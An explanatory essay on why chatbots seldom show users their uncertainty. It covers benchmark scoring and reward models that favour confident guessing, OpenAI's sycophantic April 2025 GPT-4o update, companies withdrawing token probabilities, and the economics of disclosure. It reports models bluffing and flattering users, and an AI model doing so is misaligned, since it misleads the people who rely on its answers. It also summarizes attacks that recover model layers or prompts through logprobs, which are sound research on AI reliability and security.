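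People who saw a forecast's uncertainty estimates made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than people shown only a temperature. When the forecasts became less accurate, people shown only a temperature grew reluctant to act on them, and the uncertainty estimates reduced this effect. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of frost and the road then freezes, the forecast was not simply wrong.

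A chatbot could benefit in the same way if its confidence estimates were good and its users regularly found out which answers were right, as people do when they run code it wrote.

### The missing product data

No AI company appears to have published figures on whether users who see a confidence display come back less often or cancel more subscriptions. Google might have useful data from Gemini's double-check button, which it offered to a very large number of people. But users chose whether to press it, and those who check answers probably differ from those who don't, so Google couldn't tell from this data whether the button's coloured highlighting put anyone off.

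Companies may have properly tested whether users leave when a product shows doubt, but not published the results. If such a test showed that users left, the commercial explanation would be much stronger than the public evidence suggests. Product managers may also simply assume that people want confident answers, without ever having checked. Their reason for leaving doubt out would then be commercial even if the assumption were wrong.

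## Why do training and benchmarks reward certainty?

Training removes much of the doubt from a chatbot's wording before anyone decides what the product will display. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing than by declining to answer. The ratings used to guide post-training also tend to favour plain statements over hedged ones. Both practices can produce an overconfident chatbot even if nobody at the company wants one, though companies also have commercial reasons to care about test scores and user approval.

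### Why guessing pays

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing never scores lower than leaving a blank. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while a model that says "I don't know" has none. Adam Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in an exam. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

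"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

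The remedy they propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model in advance how many. The instructions would state a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

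This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Expected score | Model is 60% sure | Model is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, no penalty for errors | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Answers, errors cost 3 points | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 |
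| Says "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The model does best by answering both times if wrong answers carry no penalty, but with the penalty it should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. Researchers could vary this threshold from question to question and check whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty for errors rises. The model would not have to state a percentage, which avoids some of the problems with verbalized confidence.

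The scoring rule can change which model looks better. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA comparison, o4-mini beat the more cautious GPT-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points on accuracy, despite making almost three times as many errors. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

Benchmark scores affect models because developers use them to decide which training methods and versions to keep. The same arithmetic would apply more directly if a company trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong scoring, but they don't measure how much of today's overconfidence comes from that scoring or test whether new scoring rules would produce more cautious models. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini while most benchmarks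 still counted only accuracy, so developers don't have to wait for benchmarks to change.

Right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, but it doesn't necessarily reward a confident tone. A grader that looks only for the right year would give the same point to "1932" and to "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1932". Such scoring therefore explains why chatbots seldom decline to answer better than it explains why they sound so sure when they do answer.

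### Tests that penalize wrong answers

Some tests do distinguish wrong answers from blanks. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a benchmark that counts unattempted questions separately, where the ideal result is many right answers and few wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues think such tests will achieve little while better-known ones still reward guessing, because a cautious model ranks lower on most of the leaderboards people look at.

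A newer test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, includes the penalty in its headline score. It consists of factual questions about business, health, law, software and other subjects. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. This is the rule Kalai's team proposed, with the threshold set at 0.5, where a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains.

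When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 on the revised test, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

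Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 means that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right, and declined or partly answered the rest. This and its net score imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini is therefore nine points behind Fable on accuracy but eight points ahead on the net score. If the net score subtracted three points for each wrong answer, Gemini would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

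The best models have become much better at this kind of test, but some still guess. When Fable 5.1 didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

A model can achieve a low rate of wrong answers by declining nearly every question, so a low rate alone is not impressive. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A high net score is harder to get this way, because a model that declines every question scores 0.

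Artificial Analysis also added the test to version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, a composite ranking of models. This was close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since the test's penalty now affected a prominent ranking. But the test was one of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later topped the index even though it was more prone to confident errors than its competitors.

### How ratings shape the wording

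In post-training, people often compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much people would like them. They then adjust the chatbot to get higher scores. If raters choose hedged answers less often, the reward model can learn to give hedges low scores, and the chatbot will learn to leave them out.

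In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) first put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and versions of Llama 2. Only 5% of answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt when the prompt didn't ask for one, compared with 65% when it did.

Across all prompts that asked for reasoning or a statement of confidence, 20% of answers used phrases such as "I'm certain" and 14% used hedges. The answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time, and the hedged ones 68% of the time. The wording was therefore badly overconfident, but a reader could still have learned something from the hedges.

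In a trivia game with 25 people, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. Removing a hedge therefore affects readers about as much as replacing it with "I'm certain", even though a plain statement may look neutral.

Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 to find out where the overconfidence came from. The original model and a version trained on example answers used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the version trained on human ratings used more expressions of certainty. The versions also differed in other ways, so this comparison alone can't prove that the ratings were responsible.

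The reward model they tested provides more direct evidence. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain replies an average score of 4.03, replies that expressed certainty 0.82 and hedged replies −1.86. The formula developers usually use to train reward models converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one reply to the other. The 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a probability above 99% that the rater prefers the plain one.

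The raters' choices were much less lopsided. In the data used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters preferred plain statements over both.

It is also unclear whether raters disliked the hedges or the answers that contained them. People hedge more when they know less, so hedged answers may have been worse on average. In that case the raters did nothing wrong, but the reward model learned to penalize hedging itself, even in correct answers.

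### The same answer with a different number

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence by keeping each answer fixed and adding a confidence score to the end, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10. Reward models consistently rated the version with the high confidence score higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answers had low confidence scores and the worse ones had high scores, the reward models chose the worse answers much more often.

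Researchers compared two chatbots before and after training on preferences. The models' stated confidence was spread over much of the scale before the training but concentrated near the top afterwards.

The bias was fairly easy to reduce. In one method, Leng and colleagues trained the reward model further so that good answers scored higher with high confidence and bad answers scored higher with low confidence. Compared with ordinary training, Llama 3 8B's calibration error on grade-school maths was 6.44 percentage points lower and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

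A second method left the reward model alone and changed the reward during training:

reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here *r* is the score of the answer without its confidence number, and the average is a running average of recent scores. If an answer scores 1 point above average and the model states a confidence of 0.9, it gets a bonus of 0.8. If the answer scores 1 point below average, it loses 0.8 for the same confidence. This discourages confident bad answers, but it doesn't teach exact percentages, because the largest bonus always comes from stating a confidence of 0 or 1. It also depends on the reward model recognizing bad answers.

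Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark for reward models. The oldest of the five was the one Zhou's team had tested. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the answers. All five models favoured a plain wrong answer over the same answer with the hedge. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

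Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the models. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separated hedged answers from plain ones, and subtracted it. The models then scored hedged wrong answers higher than before, and their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

These experiments used public reward models. The companies behind the main chatbots don't publish theirs, and they may have corrected the problem.

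Models also use overconfident wording in languages other than English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, prompting them to include expressions of certainty or doubt. GPT-4o was wrong in about 15% of the answers it worded most strongly, compared with about 22% of all its answers. Llama 3.1 70B was wrong in 39% of its most strongly worded answers. The prompts contained examples of both kinds of wording, so the study doesn't measure how often these models hedge unprompted.

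It did find that wording followed the habits of each language, with more hedges in Japanese and more certainty in German and Mandarin. This fits the argument in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) that a model's expressions of doubt reflect the texts it learned from, as well as its uncertainty and the ratings. Ratings are therefore not the only influence on how sure a chatbot sounds, but they are the influence with the most direct evidence in these studies.

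### Approval from users

Approval comes from users as well as paid raters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how feedback from ChatGPT's users contributed to a failed update. On 25 April 2025, the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

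User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a new version to a small number of users and looks at how they rate it, which answers they choose and how they use it. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

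The account shows that user approval can enter training and outweigh the judgment of expert testers. It doesn't mention hedging, so it isn't evidence that thumbs-down clicks removed doubt from ChatGPT's answers. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people rated even wrong answers well above refusals. If ChatGPT's users click in the same way, training on their clicks would teach a model to guess. Users may also click thumbs-down when they discover an error, which could discourage guessing, but they can only penalize the errors they notice.

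OpenAI also said it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, and that the results had not directly blocked launches. It promised to treat both problems as possible reasons to block a launch in future.

### Habit or commercial motive?

Right-or-wrong scoring predates chatbots. Most human exams use it, and so do benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which came from university researchers who weren't selling a chatbot. It is easy to apply and leaves little to argue about. To penalize wrong answers, someone has to decide how bad an error is, which depends on whether the question is about a drug dose or a film's release date. But convenience can't be the whole explanation, because Kalai and colleagues list several exams that do or did penalize wrong answers, such as India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

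The bias against hedging also appears in reward models built by groups that don't sell subscriptions. Two of the five models Fein's team tested came from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, and OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. This is good evidence that the bias can arise without a commercial motive, although OpenAssistant trained its model partly on preference data from OpenAI and Anthropic.

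The way companies use benchmark results shows the commercial pressure more clearly. According to OpenAI's summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, accuracy-only scores dominate leaderboards and model cards (the documents companies publish about new models), which motivates developers to build models that guess. A company that trains its model to abstain more may have to publish a lower accuracy score than its rival. If its managers also believe Xing's prediction that users would leave a chatbot that often said "I don't know", they have a reason to keep training the model to guess even if the benchmarks change.

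User approval is harder to classify because it measures whether people like an answer, which helps a company both make a useful product and keep customers. OpenAI doesn't mention revenue or subscriptions in its account, and its criticism of short-term feedback suggests that the answers people like today may not keep them as users.

Researchers have measured these biases and published ways to reduce them, so habit is a weaker excuse than it used to be. Leng and colleagues ran their training on only four graphics processors, and OpenAI's own researchers have explained why guessing raises scores. Companies that still reward guessing are choosing to do so, though the choice may be reasonable if the corrections work less well on large models. OpenAI's lower error rate on SimpleQA is evidence that at least one company has acted on the problem.

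Training also can't explain why products don't show users how confident the model is. Post-training makes token probabilities less reliable, but the model still computes them for every answer, however confident the text sounds. A company could display them without lowering the model's score on any of these benchmarks.

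## Why are token probabilities being withheld from developers?

Most companies that sell an AI product pay to use a model from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or another developer, and they can show users only what the developer's programming interface returns. A legal-research tool built on Claude can't use token probabilities to highlight doubtful words, because Claude's interface doesn't return them. OpenAI and Google used to return them for their best models but no longer do for most of the newer ones. A plausible reason is that developers fear the probabilities would help others copy their models, though that doesn't explain why their own chatbots leave out simple confidence labels.

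### Who still returns them

| Model | Does the interface return logprobs? |
|---|---|
| All Claude models | No, and they never have |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Yes, for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step |
| o1 and GPT-5 | No |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Only in some configurations, for up to 5 candidates |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
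| Gemini 2.5 | Yes, but Google is retiring these models |
| Gemini 3 series | No, though preview versions did for a while |
| Gemini 4 | Unclear |

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* is a guide for developers who want to run software written for OpenAI's models on Claude. It lists logprobs, the setting that requests token probabilities, among those that Claude's interface ignores, and the field for them is always empty. The guide names Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, so this applies to current models.

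OpenAI has changed its policy on token probabilities more than once. It didn't provide them for GPT-3.5 when Spatharioti's team ran its car experiment, but it later offered them for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Hsiao reports that o1 and GPT-5, which reason before they answer, did not return them. Some later versions of GPT-5 returned them if the developer switched reasoning off.

Even then, the feature was unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that GPT-5.2 returned the chosen token's logprob but gave a server error when they asked for two or more candidates. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted logprobs as a confidence signal got an empty list whenever the answer had to follow a fixed format.

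OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in the guide, don't have that setting.

Google was promoting logprobs shortly before it began to withdraw them. In July 2025 Dong, a Google engineer who works with outside developers, called them a direct measure of the model's confidence. Dong suggested using them to send ambiguous cases to a person, or to accept a classification only when its probability exceeded a threshold such as 90%.

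That October, developers found that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning logprobs through the Gemini API, Google's standard interface. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, they say they saw no announcement, and one found that logprobs still worked on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. Preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 also returned them on Vertex AI until one day in early 2026, according to users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*

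In summer 2026, J_Kvt asked in the Google forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the omission was a bug or a decision. Someone, apparently from Google's staff, replied that models in the 3 series no longer return logprobs and that this is intended.

It is harder to establish whether Gemini 4 returns logprobs. Google's change log for the Gemini API records the release of Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026, but doesn't mention logprobs between December 2025 and October 2026. Google is also phasing out the Gemini models that did return them. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1, 2026, and is retiring Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same way.

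Logprobs are easier to get for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested every model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, each being one model hosted by one company, 164 (23%) returned logprobs. These included all the available models from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and versions of open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The count weights obscure and popular endpoints equally, so it doesn't measure how much of the market has access.

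*Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) found that logprobs were still available from DeepSeek and from Cloudflare's hosted version of Kimi, another Chinese model. Both could return them for up to 20 candidates per token, though some reasoning models may have tighter limits.

Developers and researchers have had to give up methods that relied on logprobs. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer says they used logprobs to estimate confidence in answers based on retrieved documents, but had to remove them after switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested ways of estimating the confidence of AI systems that operate a computer. Thirteen of the methods could not run on the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, five because they needed logprobs and eight because they needed internal data that none of the three companies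 provides.

### What the companies have said

These documents and replies contain very little explanation. OpenAI's error message reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" without giving a reason, and Anthropic's guide doesn't give one either.

The forum reply about the Gemini 3 series says the change was intended but doesn't explain why Google made it. Google's newer Interactions API also seems to leave out the settings for requesting logprobs, as a developer points out in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. Few developers may have used logprobs, they may have been awkward to maintain, or Google may have preferred not to offer them.

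None of these statements mentions copying. However, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI cited competition and safety when it released GPT-4 without publishing the model's size or architecture. Token probabilities can reveal some of the same details, so restricting them would be consistent with OpenAI's stated reasons.

### What a rival could learn

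Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. It works with text alone, but probabilities make each example more informative. Suppose a model is asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and gives 1932 a probability of 0.50, 1930 a probability of 0.30 and 1931 a probability of 0.10. A rival that sees only the text learns only that the model answered 1932. It would have to ask the question dozens of times to estimate these probabilities, but logprobs provide them in a single reply. The rival can then train its own model to match them.

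*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) suggests that this may be one reason companies never returned the full list of probabilities. Another reason it gives is that the full list is large and expensive to send. OpenAI's models have a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, so every token of an answer would come with about 100,000 numbers.

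Probabilities can also expose a model's design. Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They also determined the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's network, which gives a clue to the model's overall size. Finlayson and colleagues separately estimated the same width for less than $1,000. Carlini's team warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

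The final layer is only a small part of a model, and Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. They don't think companies need to change what their interfaces return. The attacks also relied on a second interface setting, and the team concluded that removing it would be an effective defence, while removing logprobs alone might not be.

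The dates don't suggest that these attacks caused the recent withdrawals. Both papers appeared in March 2024. More than a year later, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with up to 20 logprobs per token. In July 2025, Google announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, even though most of Carlini's team worked at Google DeepMind.

A desire to prevent distillation fits the pattern better. The models that no longer return logprobs are the strongest ones, which rivals have most to gain from copying. OpenAI's reduction from 20 candidate tokens to 5 also fits, because a developer judging how sure the model was of an answer mostly needs the probabilities of the tokens it chose, while someone copying the model benefits from seeing many alternatives. But the strongest models are also the ones that reason before answering, so an engineering reason for withholding logprobs would produce much the same pattern.

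Companies may also withhold token probabilities to protect the hidden instructions they usually include in a commercial chatbot's input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that even the 20 highest scores can contain details of the input that the user didn't ask about. Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier work in which logprobs helped to reconstruct a prompt.

Withholding logprobs also makes it harder for outsiders to monitor the company. Chauvin and colleagues sent the same one-letter prompt to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and looked for sudden shifts in the logprobs. They found 37 suspected changes that the hosting companies hadn't disclosed, none of them at OpenAI. At GPT-4.1's prices, this method would cost 14 cents a year per model, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that used only the text. Finlayson and colleagues also present the leaks they found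 as a way to hold companies accountable. A company might prefer to avoid this scrutiny, but there is no direct evidence that any company withdrew logprobs for that reason.

### Reasoning models and engineering

Companies have a respectable technical argument for withholding token probabilities from reasoning models. If a model has already chosen its answer in its hidden reasoning, the probabilities in the visible answer can mislead developers. The probabilities in the reasoning are more informative, but returning them along with their tokens would reveal text that the company wants to keep private.

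This is a reason for caution, but models that reason before they answer can still return logprobs. One developer obtained them from Gemini 2.5 Pro on Vertex AI, and Chauvin and colleagues collected them from two other reasoning models, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1.

The software that runs the models doesn't prevent companies from providing token probabilities either. *Echoes within the Reasoning* lists NVIDIA's serving software, which companies use to run models quickly and cheaply, among the systems that can return them. OpenAI or Google may have built their own systems in a way that makes this harder. One user in the OpenAI thread about GPT-5 speculates that OpenAI had been running a separate calculation to produce logprobs that hid information about special tokens, and then abandoned it. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this in the thread.

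A simpler possibility is that logprobs were a nuisance to maintain. The server errors and empty lists in GPT-5.2 are what you would expect if a little-used feature kept breaking as OpenAI added others. Google also had trouble supplying logprobs, or was wary of doing so. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reports hitting a daily limit on requests with logprobs after three calls.

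All three companies have also been removing controls over how a model chooses its tokens. Newer Claude models reject any temperature other than the default, Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026, and OpenAI tells developers to remove it when GPT-6 is reasoning. The loss of logprobs may be part of a wider move towards simpler interfaces that return a finished answer. Simpler interfaces also reveal less to competitors, so the two motives are hard to separate from outside.

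### The case for restoring access

An article published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, argues for bringing back logprobs. It attributes some of the perceived unreliability of language models to their interfaces, because developers can't see when a model gave two answers similar probabilities. It says companies should return at least the 20 most likely tokens and their logprobs at each step, for the hidden reasoning as well as the answer, and describes withholding them as "a policy choice, not a technical limitation".

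The article points out that token probabilities would take companies almost no computation to provide. A company that wanted to keep its main interface simple could offer a separate one for advanced users. OpenAI and Google already run more than one interface. The article also warns that developers who can't get what they need may move to cheaper and more open models.

The article accepts that distillation is a serious concern and infers that companies withhold logprobs to prevent it. It also notes that companies have reportedly hidden their models' reasoning partly for the same reason, which makes the inference more plausible.

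Granting the request for 20 logprobs on every reasoning token would give a rival far more than most developers need, and a company worried about copying could hardly be expected to agree. The case is much stronger for returning only the probability of each token in the visible answer. Developers could use these probabilities to flag an uncertain classification or highlight a doubtful date, although the probabilities would be less useful for models that reason before answering. A developer sorting text into categories could usually spot a close call from the probabilities of the two or three most likely labels.

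### How much would a label give away?

A company can also show confidence without releasing any probabilities. It could compute them on its own servers and label each sentence as high, medium or low confidence. Each label would reveal at most log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

For comparison, if the company rounded every probability in a 20-token sentence to one of 16 levels, each would take 4 bits. Real interfaces return much more precise figures.

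| What the company returns for the sentence | Values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| One three-level label | 1 | 1.58 bits |
| The probability of each chosen token | 20 | 80 bits |
| 20 probabilities for each token | 400 | 1,600 bits |

The 400 probabilities can carry about a thousand times as much information as the label, even without counting which alternative tokens they belong to. The ratio could be smaller, because probabilities in the same list constrain one another. But the label would usually carry less than its maximum too. If 90% of sentences were labeled "high", 8% "medium" and 2% "low", the label would carry only about 0.54 bits on average.

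The label also adds little to the text a rival can already collect. A million sentences of this length take up about 90 megabytes as plain text, and their labels take up at most 0.2 megabytes.

Even a few well-chosen bits of information can be valuable. A rival could use the confidence labels to throw out doubtful answers before training its own model on the rest. It might also learn more by sending many slightly different questions and watching when the label changed. But companies can limit how many questions an account asks, and a rival can already look for doubtful answers by asking the same question several times and comparing the replies.

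The risk of copying is therefore a good reason to withhold raw logprobs from developers, but it only weakly explains why ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't show confidence labels. The companies that make these apps also control the models, so they could show users a label without giving developers any probabilities.

Companies that build on someone else's model can estimate confidence without logprobs, but they need extra computing or their own detector. The model's owner could make this easier by returning a confidence label for each sentence with the text. The maker of the legal-research tool could then mark a doubtful court date without seeing the probability behind it.

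## Why doesn't competition make companies show uncertainty?

A company that could label doubtful claims without giving away its model could use the labels to win customers from rivals. Economists argued in the 1980s that nearly every company would disclose how reliable its product is, because buyers would assume the worst about those that didn't. This hasn't happened with chatbots. That reasoning holds only if buyers notice what a company leaves out and trust what it discloses, and chatbot users have trouble with both. In some markets for advice, competition even makes sellers overstate their confidence.

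### How silence should unravel

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose three companies sell AI assistants whose answers are right 95%, 80% and 65% of the time. Each company can prove its own figure at no cost. Users know the three figures, but not which assistant has which.

If all three companies stay silent, users expect any assistant to be right 80% of the time, the average of 95%, 80% and 65%. The company with the 95% assistant does better by disclosing its figure. Users then know that the other two assistants are the 80% and 65% ones, so they expect 72.5% from each, and the company with the 80% assistant gains by disclosing too. Users can then work out that the last company's assistant is right 65% of the time, even if that company stays silent. Economists call this process unraveling.

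The argument is about the reliability of a whole product, but similar reasoning applies to a confidence display, which rates individual answers. A company whose confidence signal catches most errors should want to prove it, and users should suspect that companies without a display have no signal worth showing.

### Where the argument breaks down

Buyers often aren't sceptical enough when a seller withholds information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were right on average.

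Chatbot users seldom get that feedback, and because none of the big chatbots normally shows how confident it is, users have little reason to notice that this information is missing. A column on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence means.

Unraveling can stop even if many buyers are suspicious. Suppose half of users assume that any silent assistant is right 90% of the time, and the other half reason as Grossman and Milgrom expected. After the company with the best assistant discloses its accuracy, the first half would still expect 90% from a silent assistant and the second half would expect 72.5%, for an average of about 81%. The company with the 80% assistant then does slightly better by staying silent. The 90% is hypothetical, but Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate how often a model's fluent explanations are right.

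The drawbacks of a display can have the same effect. A company has to build and test it, and may lose users who dislike it. Suppose these drawbacks do as much damage as losing 10 points of perceived reliability. The company with the 95% assistant still discloses, because 85 is better than 80, but the company with the 80% assistant doesn't, because 70 is worse than 72.5. If the damage were more than 15 points, none of the companies would disclose.

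For competition to work, users must also be able to check and compare what companies disclose. One company might write "low confidence" beside claims with a 20% chance of being wrong, and another only beside claims with a 50% chance. A user would have to check hundreds of labeled answers to notice the difference. Independent testers could measure it with thousands of questions, but they would have to repeat the tests for each new model, and labels that are accurate for trivia might be inaccurate for tax law.

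Unraveling often stops partway in other markets too. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites research on voluntary nutrition labels, which makers of better products tend to use and makers of worse ones often don't. AI companies similarly publish benchmark results that flatter their models. But buyers' trust explains only why the weaker companies stay silent, since the company with the best product should still want to prove it.

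### What the best company could gain

Erlei and colleagues simulated a market to see how people use information about the quality of AI systems. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a photo showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to get about 55% right on their own.

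Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy score, which was high for all the good systems and for a third of the lemons. The number of lemons among the ten systems varied between groups. Each right decision earned 30 coins. In the table, the two middle columns follow from the design, and the last gives the measured effect of showing scores.

| Lemons among the ten | Chance a random system is right | Chance a high-scoring system is right | Extra coins per ten decisions |
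|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 (not significant) |

With three lemons (bad systems), seeing the scores led people to make about one more right decision in ten. They chose better systems but didn't hand more decisions to the AI. The scores helped less as lemons became more common, because a high score was then a weaker sign of quality. Seven of the eight high-scoring systems were good when there were three lemons, but only one of the four was good when there were nine.

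Another 30 people also faced nine lemons but could see the quality of each system's training data, so they could identify the good system with certainty. They handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, although the good system was right 90% of the time. They earned about a fifth less than they could have by always using it. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have overrated their own judgment, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI.

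With nine lemons, full disclosure raised the good system's share of all decisions from roughly 3% to more than half. In the other groups with nine lemons, people handed over about a third of their decisions, and those who saw no scores gave only about one in ten of those to the good system.

A real company could expect a much smaller gain. No leading chatbot is as bad as these lemons, so proof of quality would do less to distinguish the best one. The researchers also supplied the scores, so sellers couldn't exaggerate or withhold them, and the scores described whole systems instead of individual answers. The experiment shows that people can use credible information about quality, but it doesn't test whether competition would lead companies to provide it.

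### Educating a rival's customers

A company with a better product may gain little by warning people about its rivals. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) studied products with hidden costs, such as printers that need expensive ink. They cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Other economists had argued that competition would solve this, because an honest firm could inform buyers and win their business.

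Gabaix and Laibson use a hotel example to show why competition might not. A room costs Hilton $100 to supply, but guests spend $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost Hilton nothing, so Hilton can advertise the room at $80 and break even. A rival called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras and warns travellers about Hilton's prices. A traveller who believes the warning can still book Hilton for $80 and avoid the extras, for example by bringing a mobile phone. If the traveller counts that inconvenience as a $10 cost, Hilton is still effectively cheaper, at $90, and Transparent has paid for a campaign that wins it no customers.

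Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". In their model, firms can profitably keep the price of extras hidden if

share of unaware buyers > cost of avoiding the extras ÷ highest price a firm can charge for them

In the hotel example, only unaware guests buy the extras at $20, but everyone buys them at $10 because avoiding them is no cheaper. The hotel therefore earns more at $20 when the share of unaware guests is above the threshold of 10 ÷ 20, or half.

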